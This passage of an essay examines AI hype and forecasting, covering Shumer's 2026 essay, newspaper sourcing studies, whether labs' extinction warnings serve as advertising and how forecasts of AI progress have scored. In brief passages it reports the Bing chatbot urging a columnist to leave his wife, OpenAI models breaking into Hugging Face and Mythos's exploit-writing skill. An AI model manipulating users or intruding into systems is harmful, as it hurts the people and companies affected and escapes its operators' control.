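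Other critics objected to the essay's effect on readers. Nine days after printing it, Fortune ran a reply by Chilson and Frazier (2026) with a title borrowed from Shumer's, *Something big is happening in AI*. They accept that AI can do long and complex tasks very quickly, but call his tone irresponsible because frightened voters press legislators to restrict AI. Both work with the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, and in the reply they recommend laws that would limit what governments can do about AI. Their objection would be just as strong if everything Shumer said were true, so it isn't evidence that he was wrong.

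Shumer's own record is more relevant. In September 2024 he announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama model, as the best open model in the world. He published test scores to support the claim, but outside testers could not reproduce them. Some users found signs that the online version was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. The developer who had worked on the model with Shumer denied this. Shumer apologised and said he had got ahead of himself. The developer later traced some of the inflated scores to a mistake in the code that calculated them. Marcus recalls that many people saw the affair as a fraud, but an honest but careless person could have made the same announcement.

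Either way, the affair is a good reason to discount any claim in the essay that relies on Shumer's word, such as that the finished apps were usually perfect. It doesn't affect the credibility of OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.3 Codex or METR's measurements, which other people made and published.

### Which of Shumer's claims had held by December 2026

Ten months later, his claims about the technology had done better than his critics expected.

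| Claim in February 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is still improving quickly and has not hit a wall | True. AI disproved Erdős's conjecture in May and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November |
| AI can work alone for hours on software | True of many tasks, but not reliably |
| AI is helping to build its successors | True |
| The best models of February will be obsolete within a year | True. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September |
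| If AI can do a task even roughly, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months | False as a general rule |
| AI might be capable of "massive disruption" by the end of 2026 | Too vague to score |
| Half of entry-level office jobs could go within one to five years | Not due until 2030 |

The length of tasks AI could complete grew at least as fast as Shumer suggested. He cited METR's November 2025 result of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026 METR published estimates of about 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2 and then about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April, could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. Anthropic also describes Claude's growing part in its own engineering and research. The company has an interest in making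 such claims, but METR made the 16-hour measurement.

The six-month promise failed because it assumed that AI would soon be able to fully do any task it could already partly do, which is the first-step fallacy again. In February AI could already do a rough version of a lot of office work, and the essay's author had seen this happen in his own job. By Patel's account, even GPT-6 still could not take over all of that work in November.

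The comparison with Covid has also proved a poor guide to speed. Within ten months of February 2020, the pandemic had closed schools and offices around the world, but ten months after Shumer's essay, most people were working in much the same way as before. American payroll data to June showed falling employment in exposed occupations only among the young. Shumer did say, near the middle of the essay, that the effects would take time to spread through the economy, but readers are more likely to remember his opening about a world that changed in three weeks.

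Dismissing the essay because of Shumer's interests or the Reflection affair would have led readers to misjudge the technology, although the essay implied far more disruption to work by December than there was.

### Whom newspapers quote

Newsrooms choose which claims to repeat and whom to ask about them. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, covered 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

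*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained students coded whether each article emphasised AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether the people it quoted had a stake in the system under discussion. University researchers describing their own inventions counted as having a stake. About three quarters of the articles quoted someone from a company.

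| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the system | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The subject of an article may determine both its sources and its tone, so this pattern does not prove that quotations change the tone. A reporter writing about a new product will naturally call the company that makes it, and one writing about a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer. Journalists can also raise doubts themselves. At The New York Times, 38% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasised costs, compared with 7% at The Wall Street Journal.

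Vicsek and colleagues found little hype. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor complaints that AI had disappointed, and the complaints were more common than the promises. The promises usually filled only a sentence or two and came from people in the industry. Five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job losses. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, except when someone was criticising them.

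However, that was the year before ChatGPT, when newspapers were writing less about AI than in 2019. Coverage surged in 2023. Of the studies of this coverage that Vicsek and colleagues review, some found more emphasis on risks than before, but another found that most coverage was still positive.

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines how this surge began, using the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures such as Altman, Musk and Hinton, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis identified four themes. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, although the models only predicted text. Journalists and users focused on uncanny behaviour, such as the Bing chatbot urging a Times columnist to leave his wife. The press described a battle between technology giants, and prominent people spoke of AI in terms of apocalypse or salvation.

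Bareis found that the Times, which ran headlines about an "A.I. Arms Race", used such language more than the heads of the companies did. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that he sometimes became concerned when people used the word "race". Pichai had reasons to play down the contest, since his company seemed to be behind and regulators were watching. Even so, a newspaper can make a story sound more urgent than the people it quotes do, without any help from their marketing departments.

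Bareis worked alone and hand-picked articles from more than 800 search results, concentrating on those about what chatbots could do. His study can show that the Times used these themes, but not how often they appeared across its coverage. Vicsek and colleagues counted every article that met their criteria, so their figures are a better guide to ordinary reporting, though for an earlier and quieter year.

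Editing can also affect the evidence that readers see. Fortune's shortened version of Shumer's piece kept the comparison with Covid, the four-hour absences and the advice about savings. It left out OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.3 Codex and the figures from METR, the parts that readers could have checked without trusting Shumer.

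## Whether warnings of danger work as advertising

Shumer's essay made people fear for their jobs. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned on X that AI could kill them, and his post drew about twice as many views as the essay. Some critics thought this was marketing too. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that predictions of disaster bring AI companies press coverage and impress investors. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, also wrote that such warnings can advertise the technology's power.

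The charge that AI labs use warnings of danger as advertising assumes both that labs issue the warnings to attract customers and that the warnings do attract them. A lab could warn for that reason and still frighten customers away, or it might attract customers with a warning it sincerely believes.

### Telling a warning from an advertisement

| Evidence | Suggests advertising | Suggests sincerity |
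|---|---|---|
| Timing | Warnings cluster around launches and fundraising | Warnings come at awkward moments for the company |
| Cost | The speaker loses nothing | The speaker gives up money, sales or a job |
| Lobbying | The company resists laws that would bind it | The company supports them |
| Later events | The danger turns out to be absent | The danger appears |

Warnings that coincide with commercial events are easy to find, because labs are nearly always launching something or raising money. Suppose a lab does one or the other eight times a year, at regular intervals, and critics suspect any warning issued within two weeks before or after. Those periods cover 32 weeks of the year, so about six in ten warnings would look suspicious even if the lab chose their dates at random.

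A better test of sincerity is what people give up to issue a warning, since those who only want to sell will seldom give up more than the publicity is worth. This test works best for individuals, because a company that delays a product may be doing so to gain a reputation for care, which is worth money. Later events are less useful for judging sincerity, because they mainly show whether the warning was true.

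### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company published a small version but withheld the full one. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing messages, though its announcement did not predict that GPT-2 would kill anyone.

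OpenAI had shown the model to journalists in advance, and headlines called it too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused the company of chasing publicity and complained that they couldn't check its results. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Two graduate students at Brown University also released their own copy in August and estimated that it cost about $50,000 to train. In November OpenAI published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

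The timing fits the claim that the warning served as advertising. In March OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI also gave up little by holding the model back, because it had nothing to sell.

Sceptics still bring up GPT-2. In June 2026 Anthropic, some of whose founders had worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI, argued that the world should have the option of pausing AI development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) replied that these were the people who had worried about a model that now seems "quaint, not dangerous". That description of GPT-2 is fair, but the misuse OpenAI described did arrive several years later, with better models. In 2026 X removed 42,000 accounts for posting automatic chatbot replies, a use much like the one OpenAI had feared.

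### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Their stakes varied. Dario Amodei had co-founded Anthropic, which had announced $450 million in new funding a week earlier. Demis Hassabis ran Google's main AI laboratory. Altman had told a Senate committee that month that he owned no shares in OpenAI, though his power and reputation depended on its success. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, was a professor, as were many of the others.

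Signing the warning committed nobody to anything, so the lab heads could have signed it whether they believed it or only wanted to promote their products. Their signatures are therefore almost no evidence of their motives. The professors' signatures are more informative. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Alexander adds that lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the warnings would make an "incredibly dumb" corporate plot.

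He concludes that the stories about corporate motives are "clearly false", which goes too far. The survey is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but it can't show why a company publicised that fear in a particular week, since an executive may believe a warning and also notice that it makes good publicity.

Others in the AI industry rejected such warnings. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the danger of extinction, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained in January 2026 that such talk was hurting the industry. Both companies stood to gain from AI that looked powerful, so they would have had good reason to warn of extinction too if doing so were a proven way to sell it.

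### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

Most of Anthropic's customers could not buy its best model, which looks costly, but the delay was short. On 9 June, nine weeks later, the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic was also short of computing power, so it may have given up fewer sales than it seemed to. The publicity was enormous, and within days the US Treasury secretary had called in the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos. By early June, Anthropic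 had filed confidentially for its stock market listing.

Outsiders could at least test the claim about hacking. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to use flaws in a program's code to break in, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding such flaws.

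Anthropic had publicised Mythos's ability to find flaws and to write working exploits for them. The claim about exploits was better supported, and it justified holding the model back because an attacker needs a working exploit. The number that made headlines, the thousands of serious flaws Anthropic said Mythos had found, was more doubtful. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which showed that AI with strong hacking skills could harm a real company.

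### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast body of text. On 8 September he announced his resignation in a thread of seven posts. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that executives toned down their fears for the press and admitted them in private. If the warnings were advertising, one would expect executives to express more fear in public than in private.

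Leaving Anthropic cost Coxon money. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he also suggested in his thread that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, which would probably make those shares worth less.

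Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks giving up the shares protects Coxon from the charge of profiting, but complains that his thread was vague and offered no proof. The reporter Ian Krietzberg similarly said that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. His resignation is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it does little to support his claims.

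Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Hubinger said this on the record while still working at Anthropic. A company preparing to sell shares does not normally want a senior scientist to tell the public that it has no plan for its product's worst danger.

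凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarises a discussion in which Anthony Ha, an editor at the news site TechCrunch, pointed out that Hubinger's figure is still a personal guess. Another Anthropic researcher, Marks, wrote that senior staff at AI companies are generally the most worried, and that the companies carry on partly because of "commercial incentives" and partly because they fear rivals that are less responsible.

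Amodei's response is harder to judge. He said on 12 September that slowing down for a year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The next day, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he accused the industry of lying about the risks for too long. The blogger paddo, in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), quotes him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but notes that Amodei's plan for pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei accepted Coxon's description of the danger but proposed a remedy that would cost his company much less.

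*Anthropic self-improvement, pause* suggests that even a real pause might suit Anthropic, because its revenue would continue while its competitors stopped advancing. This is doubtful because Anthropic has committed to buying huge amounts of computing power, and a pause would make it harder to earn the money to pay for it.

Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September. When Jan Leike left OpenAI with a similar warning in May 2024, his post drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that Coxon's argument was not obviously different from Leike's, but that the public had become much angrier about AI's data centres. Lichtenberg also points to the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning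 as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his warning.

Some sceptics suspected a campaign because The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and because three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls this opportunistic media coordination and believes that Coxon acted in good faith. The planning shows that Coxon wanted people to hear his message, but it isn't evidence that he was promoting Anthropic's products.

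Two of the harshest critics also think the fear is genuine. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the extinction claim "completely unsubstantiated" but says the researchers "got spooked by their own card tricks". The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, blames a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. Newport says the labs are "acting outside market interest", since they could stop building the most dangerous kinds of AI agent and lose almost no revenue.

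### Whether the warnings help business

Li measured how talk about AI affects the share prices of ordinary companies. No comparable study seems to exist for the labs' warnings of catastrophe, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Two days after Coxon's thread, Peck (2026) reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that investors were untroubled, and called the potential for apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". Being bullish is a stronger reaction than being untroubled, because investors who ignore warnings neither punish nor reward the labs that issue them. According to 凤凰网's summary, Kirsten Korosec, another TechCrunch editor, argued for the stronger effect, saying that the market may value a lab more highly if its models seem dangerous, because danger suggests ability. Anthropic's successful listing in November is consistent with her argument, but could also have happened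 if investors cared only about revenue.

Business customers have not abandoned the labs that warn of danger. Menlo Ventures estimated that in 2025 Anthropic, probably the lab that warns most, took 40% of companies' spending on language models, compared with OpenAI's 27%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Claude's strength in programming is also a simpler explanation for its popularity than fear. Newport reports that Gary Marcus has called for a boycott of both labs' consumer products, but that call is not evidence of lost sales.

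Anthropic's caution lost it a government customer. At the end of February 2026, the Pentagon moved to cut it off after the company refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The dispute was not about extinction, but it shows that a company can gain many customers by taking a stand on safety, even if it loses one.

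Opinion polls give a company less reason to expect that warnings of danger will help it sell AI. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it was still 50% in 2025. ChatGPT was spreading over the same period, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the extinction statement. But in surveys by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025.

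By September 2026, public opinion had turned against data centres. Lichtenberg cites a poll in which 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and a count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the first quarter. People objected largely to higher electricity bills, but labs need data centres, and frightening the public seems a poor way to get them built.

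Coxon's thread also brought political trouble. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already promoting a bill to ban superintelligent models, which are the labs' main goal. The Pentagon, however, rejected the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Even so, a company that wanted free publicity would hardly choose a message that leads senators to discuss banning its future products.

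### What the labs asked governments for

In May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. In June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act, arguing that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. If warnings of danger serve as advertising, we would expect a company to warn about AI in general while resisting a particular law, as OpenAI did.

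OpenAI and Anthropic later took different positions on American laws.

| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024), which would have required safety tests on the costliest models | Opposed it | Opposed the first version, then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| California's SB 53 (2025), which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Endorsed it |
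| Political spending (2025–26) | Its president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund a group that opposes strict state laws | Gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation |

OpenAI does worse than Anthropic on this test, though Brockman's donations were personal and a company can sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state ones. Supporting SB 53 required little of Anthropic, which already published safety plans. But that support is a poor example of regulatory capture, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. That includes Anthropic and its biggest rivals but not start-ups. Altman's licensing proposal is a better example, since a regulator could refuse a licence to a new competitor.

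In 2026 people at Anthropic and OpenAI began to ask for measures that would be more expensive for their companies. Scientific American reported Anthropic's view that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that politics moves too slowly for AI and compared it to Treebeard, the ponderous tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. In July more than 1,100 staff at leading labs, including Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development.

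Pachocki said in September that he expected developers to slow their work voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Developers can easily promise a voluntary slowdown and then abandon it. Support for a binding slowdown would be much better evidence of sincerity, particularly if it set limits that a lab was about to reach.

### When every outcome counts as support

No evidence can disprove some versions of the advertising claim. If a lab's models do no harm, critics can call its warnings hype, and if the models break into another company, they can say the incident shows off the models' power. They can also say that a lab opposes regulation to protect its profits or asks for it to shut out rivals. Giving up shares doesn't end the accusation either. Eight days after Coxon resigned, Jacobin ran its essay calling insiders' warnings an aggressive sales pitch.

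Critics have also used commercial motives to explain opposite changes in tone. When the labs' leaders softened their warnings about jobs in mid-2026, the Italian newspaper Il Post suggested that apocalyptic forecasts no longer helped business. Other critics said such forecasts did help business when people at the labs spoke more harshly about extinction in September. Fear of unemployment might put customers off while fear of extinction impresses them, but critics would have to predict that difference before seeing how the labs' tone changed.

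Korosec's version is more careful. She accepts that many researchers and executives may be truly worried, and says only that their worries also suit the companies. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the effect of warnings, so evidence that researchers are sincere wouldn't count against it. Her colleague Sean O'Kane thought the recent incidents looked too messy to be planned publicity, and more like the work of companies that don't fully control their models.

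When people who defend the labs' sincerity are asked why a company that fears extinction keeps building AI, they answer that a less careful company would otherwise get there first. Coxon left Anthropic because he would not accept this reasoning. The argument may be correct, but it lets a lab behave exactly as a purely commercial company would and still describe each launch as a precaution. A lab could make its position testable by announcing what it would stop doing and under what conditions, and by letting outsiders check.

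Critics could also make the advertising claim testable by predicting that labs will warn of catastrophe more often just before they sell shares, and that the executives who would gain most from a higher share price will warn the most. Li found both patterns in ordinary companies' talk about AI. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can start looking for the same patterns in its warnings.

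## Who has forecast AI progress better, insiders or outsiders

A lab leader may predict superintelligence out of conviction or to raise money, but anyone can check the prediction later if it names an event and a date. Since 2022, AI experts have forecast AI capabilities more accurately than skilled generalists have, though both groups underestimated progress. Lab leaders have mostly been right about the direction of progress, but the dates they predicted have mostly been too early. People who expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now have also been right.

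An insider is someone who works for a company building AI or has a financial stake in one. Most studies that score forecasts compare AI experts with other people, and many of those experts are academics, so the studies are better evidence about whether knowing the field helps than about how a financial stake affects forecasts.

### The first study of AI timelines

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts contradicted one another considerably, and both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from old predictions that had already failed.

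The "Maes-Garreau law" holds that people predict AI will arrive late in their own lifetimes, just in time to benefit them. If so, predicted dates would fall shortly before each forecaster's expected death, and older people would expect AI sooner. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that a test of the law found no support for it. Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions* suggests more simply that forecasters choose 15 to 25 years because few people check such predictions, so the date only has to be far enough away for everyone to forget it.

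Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that Armstrong and Sotala's public data did not sort people into experts and non-experts. The DeepMind paper still repeated the mistaken finding nine years later.

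### What AI researchers expected

Surveys give a fairer sample than published predictions because they include people who would never have announced a date. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers against events about six years later and judged them "just right" overall.

Their successors have been less consistent. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, according to Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. But when the 2023 survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2116. A machine that beat people at every task could do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The wording of the question moved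 the date by 69 years, far more than the year of AI progress between the surveys did.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised researchers most. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a survey from December 2024 in which the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem about the equations for fluid flow, though Todd notes that validating it could take several years. In November Levent Alpöge settled another, the Riemann hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof he found with Claude.

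### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters are generalists with excellent records at predicting world events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity and the technologies connected with them. By 2025 it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

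Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
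| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters scored 0.95. The experts did better, but both groups scored far worse than they would have with a forecast of 50%.

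These four results are weaker evidence for expertise than they look. The rapid improvement of language models lay behind all of them, so they are closer to one test than to four. The experts on climate technology were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, but their optimism made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may simply be more optimistic about their own technology, which improves their scores when it does well.

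Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend. People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought human extinction was, so we can't use the tournament to judge whose warnings to believe.

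### Enthusiasts and forecasting websites

People who follow AI closely did well at predicting scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom found its partner's survey through X or a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were too optimistic about a programming test (forecasting 88% against an actual 81%) and too pessimistic about a hacking test (62% against 82%).

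The forecasters were less accurate about revenue and public opinion than about technical progress. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

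The same unevenness appeared earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts and build a track record. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of a tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. They had overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, the economic indicators.

### The expert panel since 2025

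In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regular surveys of a fixed group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 57 of whom worked in industry. The others were computer scientists, economists and think-tank staff, so this is mainly a panel of informed outsiders. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts expected much less from AI than lab leaders predicted. They gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

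Todd, who sat on the panel, compared its forecasts with events up to October 2026. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But most of the panel correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by October.

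He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that only company leaders were too optimistic. He thinks listeners should have assumed that anything a leader promised in six months would take between six and 18. He has a stake in this conclusion, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and readers accused him of believing the labs' hype. He also reports his own errors in detail, including giving only a 7% chance to a Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2027. Progress was unusually fast in the period he covers, the 18 months to October 2026, which favours anyone who made bold predictions.

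The panel's forecasts have since become bolder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Experts expected that by the end of the year, AI could complete software tasks 3.4 hours long 80% of the time. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos could complete tasks of three hours and six minutes at that success rate.

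The survey used a strict definition of AGI, requiring a commercial system to outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming one did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% by the chance of each date gives roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039, so "AGI by 2050" overstates what the experts said. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median date of 2047, and over nine months they raised their estimates of AI's impact more than the experts did. The panel's tenth survey covers benefits such as longer lives, but its forecasts are for a future too distant to score.

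### Forecasts by people in the labs

Nobody seems to have scored lab researchers as a group, but some of their individual forecasts can now be checked. Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic predicted in 2025 that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 met that prediction in February if finishing half of the tasks of that length is enough. The best result in May was only about three hours when the standard was finishing four in five tasks.

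Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, marked this false "in the relevant sense". Readers then argued over whether Amodei meant code that companies actually used, only the code at Anthropic, or any lines of code, which a trivial program can produce by the million. He was probably wrong on any sensible reading, but he was right that programming was moving toward AI-written code. By November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

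Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. That grade is fair for the economy as a whole, though programmers were already paying for agents. Anthropic said in September 2025 that its coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year.

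Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said it might happen that year and would happen in 2026 "for sure". By the time he spoke to Laurence Fink, he had moved the outer limit to the end of 2027. Each predicted date was at most two years away, as his deadlines for self-driving cars had been.

### *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*

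Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 and then started an investment fund that bets on AI. He thought it strikingly plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That deadline is still a year away, but several of his other forecasts can already be checked. Spending on data centres has grown even faster than he expected. He wrongly expected freely downloadable models to fade, but the best Chinese ones are only months behind the leaders. He also expected a single company to be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about the middle of 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September.

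*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had forecast only $38 billion for the leading company by then. Its scenario has AI becoming superintelligent during 2027, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that they considered 2027 the single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

They have graded themselves and revised their forecasts repeatedly:

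- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. Another way of averaging would have given 75% or more, but they thought it a worse guide. In July they raised their estimate to about 75%.
- In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimates slightly again in August.
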